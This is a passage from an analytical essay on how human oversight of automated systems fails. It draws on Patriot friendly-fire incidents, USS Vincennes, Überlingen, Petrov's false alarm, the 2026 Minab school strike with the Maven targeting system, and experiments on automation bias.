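Hawley had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, and in 1992 he wrote a paper warning the Army about relying on Patriot's automatic mode. The mode's logic came from Safeguard, an earlier system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and objects are easier to confuse. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked for help with a job he described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

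Hawley traced the failures back over two decades. Designers automated what they could and left the remaining tasks to operators, without working out what those tasks were or whether people could do them. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the developers did not fully fix the problem, and information about it did not reach the training courses. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 made the Army more confident, and it then cut training and put less experienced people in key positions. Crews practised drills until they could do them quickly, which made them look competent but taught them little about judging an unusual track. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had spent twelve years concentrating on ballistic missiles and had become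 less skilled at following other air traffic.

The number of friendly aircraft made this worse. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in the 30-day campaign. If the software had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms in addition to the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been false. The board also found that the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, so an aircraft's failure to answer an IFF query was much weaker evidence that it was hostile than the crews supposed.

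But crews had reason to trust Patriot. They engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. A crew that stopped to question every alarm might have let a missile through. The crews lacked a way to tell which alarms to trust.

In *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004), Robert Riggs, a television reporter embedded with a Patriot battery, describes false missile tracks appearing on the screens. Some were friendly aircraft, and others were nothing at all. Some operators wondered whether what they saw was real but had no way to find out.

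### What the Army changed

After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission for each shot. That permission would often have come too late against a ballistic missile. The restriction prevented further mistakes, but in Hawley's view it took Patriot out of the fight, and the coalition was lucky that Iraq had no more missiles to fire.

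The Army also tried to improve the judgement of the people in charge. It changed the chain of command to increase oversight of firing decisions, and tested a fire coordination centre, a larger battalion team that would see more of the air picture. Instructors added incidents like those of 2003 to the training and taught crews to question the system's classifications.

When the Army tested new Patriot software with the coordination centre in 2006, Hawley and his colleagues saw crews repeat many of the errors of 2003, including engagements of friendly aircraft. The unit had completed its training events without reaching the performance goals, so the errors may reflect poor preparation more than the new arrangement. But in 2017 Hawley was still reporting similar incidents in tests, especially when events departed from the script. Training had not become much longer, and soldiers still moved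 to other jobs before they were fully proficient.

In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) define positive human control, which the Army was trying to achieve, as a decision to shoot or not to shoot that rests on conscious problem solving rather than uncritical acceptance of a recommendation. Like Bainbridge, they think it nearly impossible for people to compensate reliably for an unreliable machine. They recommend better design and much more expertise, which they expect to reduce the risk but not remove it. This supports keeping trained people involved, but it is a weak basis for assuming that a person who can reject a recommendation will do so at the right time.

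The problem was not limited to the software Patriot used in 2003. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* reports the Navy's finding that the crew believed the ship's IFF and data link were working, although both had been failing for weeks. Someone on a radio circuit called, "Stop shooting at us," but the battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. In March 2026 Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es. The cause was still under investigation when U.S. Central Command published *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026).

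### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy's inquiry, Fogarty (1988), *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, found that the ship's Aegis combat system accurately measured the aircraft's position, course, speed and altitude. Aegis could not determine what type of aircraft it was, so people had to. Later summaries often claim, contrary to the inquiry's findings, that Aegis identified an airliner and that the crew ignored it.

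Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship detected the airliner almost at once. American forces had orders to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". The flight was 27 minutes behind schedule, which made it harder to match to the timetable. Its transponder was sending a code in Mode III, which airliners use but Iranian military aircraft sometimes used too.

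About three minutes into the flight, the ship's identification supervisor picked up a different signal, in Mode II, with a code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The Airbus was not sending it. The supervisor's equipment accepted replies only from a chosen distance, which he had to adjust by hand as the aircraft moved. He had apparently left it set on Bandar Abbas, so the signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground there. The ship's main radar system never picked up the signal, but he announced an F-14 and the crew entered the aircraft into Aegis as one. From then on, Aegis contained the crew's guess alongside its own measurements. Only one officer suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial flight.

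Captain Will Rogers had permission to fire when the aircraft came within 20 miles, but he waited, partly because it was not emitting the radar signals that an attacking fighter might. The ship broadcast repeated warnings and received no answer. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who kept the command team informed about air contacts, then began to report that the aircraft was descending and speeding up. The ship's recordings show that it was climbing the whole time, and the coordinator's own console would have displayed the correct altitude. Rogers's senior adviser on air defence had the same information on his console, but he passed on the report without checking it because he trusted the people who had made it. The large screens that Rogers used could not show altitude in real time.

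Rogers turned the firing key seven minutes after the ship first detected the aircraft. He had known about the aircraft for about four minutes and had less than one minute to make the final decision. The missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, while it was still climbing and inside its air corridor.

Navy medical specialists who studied the crew's testimony suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, meaning that people who expect an attack misread information that does not fit it. Three other crew members also believed that the aircraft was descending, but the investigators could not tell whether they had reached that view independently. As with the Patriot batteries, their agreement may have raised confidence without adding any evidence. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman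 of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also first told the public that the aircraft had been diving, moving at over 500 miles an hour and flying outside its corridor. The inquiry contradicted all three claims.

The two senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it had settled the matter, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked and an attacker could also have used a civilian code or an air corridor. Crowe was right that the correct data did not prove the aircraft was harmless. But Rogers had already held fire once when a sign of attack was missing, so a correct report of a steady climb might have led him to wait a little longer.

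The officers on Vincennes would have done better to doubt one another and read a machine's measurement. Telling people to trust machines less would have helped only the Patriot crews, who mistakenly trusted a machine's classification. Crowe recommended displaying altitude trends on the large screens and separating crucial information from the rest, and Crist ordered a correction to the rule that labelled every aircraft from Iran an assumed enemy.

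### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were crossing southern Germany at 36,000 feet, on paths that would meet near Überlingen. The controller in Zurich responsible for both was working alone at two stations while his colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled his main telephone lines and a visual conflict warning. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried repeatedly to phone him but could not get through. Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation (BFU) published its findings in 2004.

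Both aircraft carried a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and works out whether a collision is likely. If one is, the systems on the two aircraft coordinate so that one tells its crew to climb and the other tells its crew to descend. The controller noticed the conflict late and, 43 seconds before the collision, told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS told them to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend.

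The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out that TCAS was instructing them to climb. Another pilot answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who did not know about the TCAS instructions, urged them to descend faster and told them the other aircraft was to their right when it was to their left. The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided at about 34,900 feet, and all 71 people on board died.

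Flawed guidance helps explain why the Tupolev's crew followed the controller. The BFU found that the rules for using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and the Tupolev's operating manual gave more weight to controllers' instructions than to TCAS. Two Japanese airliners had already narrowly missed each other in January 2001, after one crew followed a controller's instruction that contradicted TCAS. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization changed its rules so that pilots must follow TCAS even when a controller tells them to do the opposite.

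The aircraft collided after one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. TCAS would have worked if both crews had obeyed it. The controller's instruction might also have worked if the Boeing had stayed level, since the Tupolev was already about 1,100 feet below their shared cruising altitude when they collided. Military plans depend on coordination in the same way. A commander who overrules one part of a machine plan, such as when a battalion crosses a river, can make the whole plan more dangerous if the artillery still follows the original timetable.

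### Stanislav Petrov's false alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites, south of Moscow. The system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, then reported four more. Petrov's job was to pass on warnings to his superiors, who would advise the country's leaders on whether to retaliate. He told them it was a false alarm.

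The full Soviet investigation has never become public. The story comes mainly from Petrov's interviews and from his former commander, General Yury Votintsev, who revealed it in the 1990s. Petrov may have come to remember his reasons as better than they were, so his account of them deserves more caution than the flight recordings from Vincennes.

By his account, he doubted the warning partly because a real American attack would have involved many more than five missiles. He also did not fully trust the satellite system, which was new and which he had worked on as an engineer. Operators who watched for launches by other means told him they could see none, although he was instructed to give priority to the computer's warning. Ground radars, which could detect missiles only once they came over the horizon, later showed nothing either. Investigators concluded that the satellites had misidentified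 sunlight reflecting off high clouds as rocket exhaust.

Petrov later said he had thought there was about an even chance that the attack was real. His superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep the log properly during the alarm.

### What Petrov had that the others lacked

| Case | What the machine displayed | Who was right | Independent evidence | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | An anti-radiation missile approaching | Nobody: the crew accepted a wrong classification | Almost none: the IFF query repeated one of the software's own inputs | About one minute, or under ten seconds | Two killed |
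| Patriot and the F/A-18, 2003 | A ballistic missile approaching | Nobody: two batteries and a command centre accepted a false track | Two matching reports, possibly with the same cause | Very short | One killed |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | A climbing aircraft of unknown type, which the crew then labelled an F-14 | The machine, on altitude | A timetable, which the flight's delay made harder to use | About four minutes, with less than one for the final decision | 290 killed |
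| Überlingen, 2002 | An instruction to climb | The machine: the crew followed the controller | The controller's view, based on less information about the other aircraft's next move | 36 seconds | 71 killed |
| Petrov, 1983 | Five missiles launched from the United States | Petrov, who rejected the warning | Other operators saw no launch | Several minutes | No retaliation |

Petrov had evidence from people who were not relying on the satellite computer. The crew that shot down the Tornado needed similar evidence, such as a message from headquarters that a British aircraft was due back on that route. Such information existed, but their battery was cut off from most of it.

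To check one source against another, a person also has to know which is better informed about the point in dispute. The Tupolev's crew had a second opinion from a controller who seemed to have a better view of the sky than they did, but he did not know the most important fact, which was what TCAS had told the other crew to do. The international rule of 2003 settled in advance which source pilots should follow, so that they would not have to work it out in half a minute.

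Petrov also had reason to doubt the content of the warning, because five missiles made little sense as the start of a nuclear war. They would have left the Soviet Union able to strike back. This was a judgement about how an enemy would behave, and it could have been wrong. A Patriot crew that saw a single track on a screen had no similar reason for doubt, because a lone anti-radiation missile was the kind of attack they expected.

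Waiting was easier for him because, if the attack was real, the ground radars would have detected it within minutes and his superiors could have changed their minds. Captain Rogers believed that he might lose his ship if he waited. The crew that shot down the Tornado also believed that they had to fire or die, but waiting would probably have shown them their mistake. A veto is much safer when the person using it can reverse it after seeing more evidence.

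A useful veto therefore requires independent evidence, though such evidence doesn't guarantee one. Without it, a person who approves or rejects the machine's output is mostly guessing. The evidence has to come from a source whose faults differ from the machine's, reach the person in time and bear on the point at issue. Someone also has to look at it, which did not happen with the altitude figures on Vincennes.

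### From identifying aircraft to judging plans

Investigators can usually establish an aircraft's identity after an incident. In the Vincennes case, they could compare the crew's reports with the ship's recordings and say who was wrong. A plan to cross a river has no comparable correct answer to check it against. If the crossing fails, the plan may have been bad, the troops may have carried it out badly, or the enemy may have done something unlikely. People who review plans will therefore get less feedback about their mistakes than air defence crews do, and may learn more slowly when to trust the planner.

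The cases apply best to the facts inside a plan. Asking whether a bridge can bear a tank, or whether an enemy battalion is where the map shows it, is like asking whether a track is a missile. The current use of a building on a target list is also such a fact, and it drew scrutiny after a strike hit a school at Minab during the 2026 Iran war. The F-14 label on Vincennes shows one way to get such facts wrong. A staff officer's guess entered in the planning database in the morning can appear in the machine's plan that afternoon looking like confirmed intelligence.

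Forecasts are harder to check. Petrov came closest in these cases to judging a plan when he reasoned about the five missiles, because he asked whether an enemy would attack that way. A commander can ask the same kind of question, but may have to weigh his own view of the enemy against the forecast of a planner with a better record, and nobody else can check by observation which is right. The cases provide no evidence on whether a commander has chosen the right objectives.

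The people in these cases had from seconds to several minutes to act, far less than a headquarters usually has for a campaign plan. More time would have helped the Patriot crews because there were facts they could have checked, but it does little to help anyone evaluate a forecast that can't be tested before the operation.

These cases can show how oversight fails, but they don't give an error rate. Investigators write reports about disasters, and journalists write about a man who may have prevented a nuclear war. They rarely write about an operator who correctly ignores a false track, or one who wrongly doubts a correct warning without causing harm.

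Even the Patriot figures do not show how often crews caught the machine's mistakes. Two of the 11 American engagements in 2003, or 18 percent, hit friendly aircraft, but that is a share of the engagements, not of the mistakes. If crews fired at two false tracks, they caught half of the errors if they saw four, and 98 percent if they saw a hundred. Riggs's account suggests that there were more than two, but nobody has published a count. Researchers can measure the catch rate only if they know how many mistakes people were shown, which in practice means running experiments.

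## Speed of review and the Minab school strike in the 2026 Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, with help from the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled program. One building they hit was a primary school in the southern city of Minab. The strike raises the questions of whether anyone had time to review so many targets and what the reviewers looked at.

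### What Maven does

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017. According to Democracy Now!, Google was an early partner but left after more than 3,000 employees signed a letter opposing the work, and the data company Palantir took over. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines satellite images, intelligence reports and other data in one program. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes staff planning a strike in the system by clicking and dragging. Maven can suggest targets, help staff rank them, and recommend munitions and fuel. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents for it.

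With Maven, 20 people in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did a targeting job that had taken 2,000 in 2003, according to CSET. Many of the 2,000 were probably passing messages and copying coordinates, and losing that work is not a concern. But fewer people now see each target before a missile is launched.

Maven is a decision support system, and Pentagon officials stress that it does not select or remove targets independently, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. Maven also cannot correct outdated entries in the military's main intelligence databases.

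### From database to approval

A deliberate target is one that staff choose in advance, such as a barracks or a radar station. US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, keeps a list of such targets that the United States has compiled over decades, and military lawyers examine it. Much of the information behind the list is stored in MIDB, a database from the 1980s that people still update largely by hand. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* (2026), which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that MIDB's replacement is years late and that at least two other intelligence databases are not connected to the official target database.

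In the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, reviewers recheck that the targets are legitimate. Albergotti's sources said reviewers who notice something odd commonly send the site for a computer-vision check, which can compare satellite images pixel by pixel. Staff can also carry out target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A commander then decides whether to strike.

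People take part at every stage of this process, but several stages can depend on the same database entry. If that entry lists a school as a naval facility, a lawyer who correctly confirms that a naval facility is a lawful target has approved a strike on the school.

### One target every 86 seconds

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. The average over the whole campaign was lower, at about one every four minutes over 38 days. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) put the total at more than 2,000 targets on 5 March, and Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, put it at more than 5,500 on 11 March. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports 13,000 by the one-month mark. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) cites a Centcom fact sheet for more than 13,000 in 38 days,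 and Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* attributes the same figure to the White House.

The 86-second figure does not measure how long a reviewer spent on each target, because several teams can work at once and staff had prepared many of the first day's targets long before the war. For example, if 40 reviewers had each worked two 12-hour shifts on the 1,000 targets before the first strike, they would have had nearly an hour for each one. Ten reviewers working a single shift would have had about seven minutes. Nobody has published the real numbers, so the tempo of the strikes is weak evidence of how carefully anyone reviewed the targets.

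The time available also depends on the reviewer's rank. A commander who spent one minute on each of 1,000 targets would need almost 17 hours. If he approves an opening strike as a single plan, he is mostly approving its aims, priorities and level of risk, and trusting others to have checked the individual targets.

The proportion of suggestions that reviewers rejected would be better evidence of the quality of review than the number of strikes. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says that Maven, with Claude built in, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, about as many as American forces hit. The targets suggested may not have been the same as those hit, and a low rejection rate could mean either that the suggestions were good or that nobody examined them closely.

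Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the windows for reviewing intelligence were "exceedingly small" and that mistakes would follow. His warning probably applies best to targets that staff find during the fighting, because a missile launcher on a truck may leave within the hour, while Centcom could study a fixed building for years. By July, O'Connor writes, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. Staff would have had less time to review any targets added after that.

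### The strike on the school

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood next to a base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and had once been part of it. Iran had fenced off the building and turned it into a school more than a decade earlier, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). When the staff learned that bombs had begun falling on Tehran at around 9:40 a.m., they called parents to pick up their children, but many children were still waiting when the missiles hit.

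A UN fact-finding mission reported that two American cruise missiles hit the school. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) counts three missiles on the compound as a whole, and the Associated Press could not establish how many munitions hit the school itself.

Counts of the dead also differ. The UN mission reported 157, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The monitoring group Airwars (2026) gives a minimum of 157 and a maximum of 168, the number that Iranian state media use. Its minimum is the firmest because it has identified 157 victims by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. O'Connor gives 156 dead, including 120 children. Some other reports gave higher counts, such as Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*, which reported at least 175.

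### How the wrong label survived

American intelligence had listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility for years. But satellite images showed a school with its own walls and entrances, a playground and sports markings, according to Chennamkulath (2026) in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. Albergotti adds that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

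One analyst noticed the changes and in 2019 recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the people who developed targets. Colleagues reviewed the building several times after it became a school, but nobody updated its database entry. The images staff used for the strike were seven years old, according to New York Times reporting cited by The Decoder.

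The repeated reviews could have made the entry look more reliable than it was. A reviewer who sees that colleagues have checked a site several times has reason to move on to the next one. But if every reviewer read the same entry and looked at the same old photographs, the later reviews added almost nothing to the first. Similarly, the second Patriot battery added little to the first battery's report of a missile.

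The Pentagon had also cut the number of specialists who looked for civilians by about 90 percent. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), a Russian-language summary of a Bloomberg investigation from September, reports that the Centcom team went from ten people to one and that none of these specialists examined the Minab site before the strike. One person working for 48 hours without sleep would have had less than three minutes for each of 1,000 targets, while ten people would have had almost half an hour. A larger team might still have missed the school, but it could have picked out the riskiest sites, such as those where the photographs were years old and the buildings stood beside a base.

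Another Pentagon office, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, had been updating the no-strike lists, which name schools, hospitals and other protected places. Wes Bryant, who worked there, told the Associated Press that staff knew the list was out of date. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then shrank the office, and the updates stopped.

It remains unclear whether staff ordered the optional vetting or the computer-vision check. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work.

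### People, old data or Maven

In March, less than three weeks after the strike, Albergotti reported that people, not AI, were to blame. He cited former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, who said that analysts had missed changes in the satellite images and had either missed public information about the school or failed to enter it in the database. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than people can and an internet search might have been enough to prevent it.

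In Bloomberg's September account, officials involved in the Pentagon's own review described compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI, in addition to outdated intelligence and a wrong classification. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven included the site in its recommendations for the first day and had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Some Centcom staff had too much confidence in Maven's recommendations. Калинин reports that some of them expected it to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence on its own.

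Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the source data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike. The company has a fair point about the origin of the error, because a staff using paper maps made from the same database would have had the same wrong label and might well have fired at the same building.

The two accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. Albergotti mainly explains where the mistake came from, while Bloomberg's sources help explain why nobody caught it. Albergotti may also be right that some AI system could have found the school, but that would have helped only if somebody had set up such a system to check this site. Staff who wrongly believed that Maven was already doing so had less reason to check for themselves. Failing to check for that reason would be an omission error caused by automation bias.

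If both accounts are right, reviewers had to notice an anomaly before anyone would send a site for the computer-vision check, while some staff assumed that Maven would flag anomalies for them. Each safeguard looked sensible on its own, but a site could pass both without anyone comparing an old photograph with a new one.

The evidence for overreliance is weaker than the evidence for the bad database entry. It comes from anonymous officials, who may prefer to share the blame with a contractor. Nobody has said how many staff held the mistaken belief or whether they handled this target. Elish worried about blame falling on the nearest operator, but after Minab the Pentagon could also blame the software instead of its own decision to cut the people who looked for civilians.

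"Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," Centcom's commander, Cooper, said on 11 March, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. He added that AI can turn processes that took hours or days into seconds. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Centcom, said in October that he believed a person had also made the final decision at Minab. That is likely, since neither account claims that software ordered the strike. But human approval did not protect the school, because the person who gave it apparently did not know the school was there.

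### The unreleased investigation

The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but it has not published its findings. CNN later reported that the military had delayed a related intelligence review (cited in The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). In July members of Congress demanded the results (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Hegseth said the report would come out "when the appropriate time is right".

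In October, IBTimes UK's *Hegseth Advisers Plan to Withhold Report on US Strike* (2026) described a plan to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The findings were still unpublished when O'Connor wrote on 26 November. After an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

The United States has not formally admitted that it hit the school. Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, and President Trump said in the summer that he did not think the United States was responsible. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

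Centcom has nevertheless made dozens of changes to Maven with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office, according to The Yeshiva World. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Staff also use more public information and have stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets. The greater use of public information is the most promising change, because a school's listing in a business directory does not depend on an American analyst's old entry. However, some staff trusted Maven to find stale data before it could do so reliably, and the new flags may lead them to trust it even more.

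### Checking the answer afterwards

Larry Lewis founded the Center for Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence at the Center for Naval Analyses and has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm. He thinks the argument over whether people or machines decide is partly misplaced. He told O'Connor that, in his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody checked, and that AI can speed up this kind of error when it merely copies existing military tasks. He thinks the larger risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". Without such checks, a military cannot tell whether its tools are helping, and it does not learn from its mistakes. He adds that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they do not get them.

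Checking afterwards has a practical advantage at a high tempo because the checkers can work slowly through a random sample. Suppose, for illustration, that one target in 200 was wrongly labelled. A list of 13,000 targets would then include 65 mistakes. A team that thoroughly investigated 300 targets chosen at random would have about a 78 percent chance of finding at least one. It would also begin to learn what kind of entry tends to be wrong, such as old photographs or converted buildings, so reviewers could focus on those.

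Lewis's proposal comes too late to help the first victims. Satellite images taken after a strike can confirm that a building collapsed but not who was inside, so the checkers may need local reports that take months to gather. The campaign could be over before they found a pattern in the first day's errors.

For deliberate targets, though, officers could do much of the same sampling before a war. Centcom built its list over decades, and in peacetime an officer could have drawn 300 entries from it and compared each one with current photographs and public records. At an hour per entry, this would take one person less than eight weeks. The result would be an error rate for the list, which a commander needs more than another signature on each target.

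Investigators can learn less from results about a whole plan than about a single target. They can still check the plan's individual claims against what happened, including how long a river crossing would take, how much fuel it would use and when the enemy would move.

### Which plans leave time for review

A Patriot crew facing an incoming missile has about a minute at most, which is too short for a useful review of a plan. Speed can also save lives without much loss of oversight. The Washington Institute cites an Air Force general who credited AI with cutting the time needed to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Turning away because of a false warning usually does a pilot less harm than receiving a true warning half an hour late.

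Most planning above that level allows hours or days for review, and a campaign plan may allow weeks. The normal cycle for planning a day's air sorties takes 72 hours, according to CSET, and reviewers of fixed targets normally have the last day or two before a strike. The opening attack of a war can allow more time than later attacks because the attacker chooses the date. The attacker may still have to hurry if an enemy leader is about to change location. The Minab school and the base beside it were fixed sites, so the United States could have postponed the strike by a day without losing the target.

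CSET suggests that AI could allow the Air Force to revisit the 72-hour cycle. If software cuts the time needed to draft an air plan from two days to an hour, a commander can use the saved time to review the plan or to issue plans more often. Cooper praised AI for helping leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react", which is a good reason for speed against a moving enemy but not against a building.

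A fast planner can also waste the time a headquarters has set aside for review. Suppose a staff spends two days checking an air plan, and new intelligence arrives two hours before takeoff. A human staff would probably alter a few sorties and leave the rest alone. A machine planner can rewrite the entire plan in seconds, and the commander may then approve a version that nobody has read. He could avoid this by requiring the planner to change as little as possible after a fixed hour and to list every change, so that his staff have ten new items to check instead of several hundred.

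## Experiments on people checking machine advice

Experimenters plant mistakes in the machine's advice so they can measure how often people catch them. Most have planted false warnings or wrong labels, which are easy to score. The experiment in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) comes closest to a commander's position because the planted mistake was a bad plan.

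### Pilots and a route between two storms

Thirty airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, each worked through four problems on a desktop flight planner. In each one, bad weather threatened the planned route, and the pilot had to decide what the aircraft should do. Ten pilots drew their own routes on a map, and the computer worked out fuel, altitudes and arrival times. Ten more could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. For the last ten, the computer suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem, although they could still draw others.

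The bad plan came up on a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio. The software treated weather forecasts as certain, so it suggested an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms, which could have merged because summer storms in Texas are volatile. One of the ten pilots who drew their own routes chose to fly between the storms, compared with three of those who could ask the software for a route and four of those who got its suggestion automatically. The groups were so small that the difference could be luck. If the software's design had no effect, a gap at least as wide as one against four would still appear about three times in ten.

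How the pilots reached their decisions is more informative than the totals. Nine of the ten who got the automatic suggestion also worked out a different kind of route in detail, so they were not simply accepting the suggestion. Several rejected a western route because the forecast showed moderate turbulence along its last third, then settled on the eastern route without examining it as closely. One later told the researchers that he actually preferred the western route. A military staff that rules out options by finding faults in them can make the same mistake, and end up choosing the machine's plan because nobody looked for its faults too.

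Drawing a route themselves made pilots think harder about the forecast. On a flight from Portland to the Chicago area, 18 of the 20 pilots who could get a finished route from the computer took the reasonable route it suggested. Of the ten who drew their own, only two chose that route and six stayed farther from the storm. These ten had to choose each leg in turn, with the map zoomed in where the shorter route passed close to the forecast storm, and at that point they began to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Pilots with a finished route mostly looked at a map of the whole country, which showed the route clear of the weather.

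Drawing their own routes protected some pilots from the machine's mistake, but it also led some to less efficient routes. Between Oakland and Joliet, four of the ten pilots who drew their own routes went south into headwinds, which used about 3 percent more fuel and took eight minutes longer. All but one of the other 20 pilots went north. On the way to San Antonio, one pilot drew a path around the entire storm that used 24 percent more fuel than the western route.

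*Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith, 1997) added results from 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground. Smith concluded that a recommendation given early in a person's thinking affects how he sees the situation as well as how he compares the options. A poor recommendation can strongly push him towards a poor decision. A commander who hears the machine's plan at the start of a briefing may therefore judge later facts by whether they fit it.

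### A fact the software did not have

In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) tested software that lacked an important fact. They asked 32 professional pilots from German airlines where they would land if they could not reach their destination. Eight pilots had a table of airports with no AI. Another eight had a version that recommended up to three airports and marked any weaknesses in yellow or red.

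In one scenario, an airport closure forced a diversion, and the AI's top recommendation was Hanover. Hanover was running out of capacity because of heavy traffic, which the AI did not consider. The researchers had told the pilots that the AI ignored anything missing from the table. Even so, six of the eight pilots given recommendations chose Hanover without considering traffic, compared with one of the eight without AI. The two pilots given recommendations who did consider traffic had both set the recommendations aside and worked out their own options first.

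The airline also listed Hanover among its preferred airports, so the six pilots had another reason to choose it. Their mistake was an omission of the kind that appeared throughout the machine-written briefs in MA-Bench. Every figure in the table was accurate, so checking them would not have revealed the problem. The remedy was to call air traffic control, but a pilot had to think of doing so.

### False alarms in the cockpit

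The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka began studying automation bias in the 1990s, using simulated flights. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) asked students to watch a set of gauges. Some also had a computer aid, usually right, that told them when something needed attention. When the aid missed an event, students with the aid responded 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students with only the gauges. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though the gauges, which they knew were reliable, contradicted it.

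Professional pilots also made such errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, showed airline pilots a false engine-fire message while the other instruments indicated a healthy engine. The pilots shut the engine down, and many later remembered signs of fire that had never appeared. Telling pilots they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference, but those who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors. Supporters of having a commander approve each plan expect responsibility to make him more careful. This result suggests that his care may depend more on his own sense of responsibility than on the regulation.

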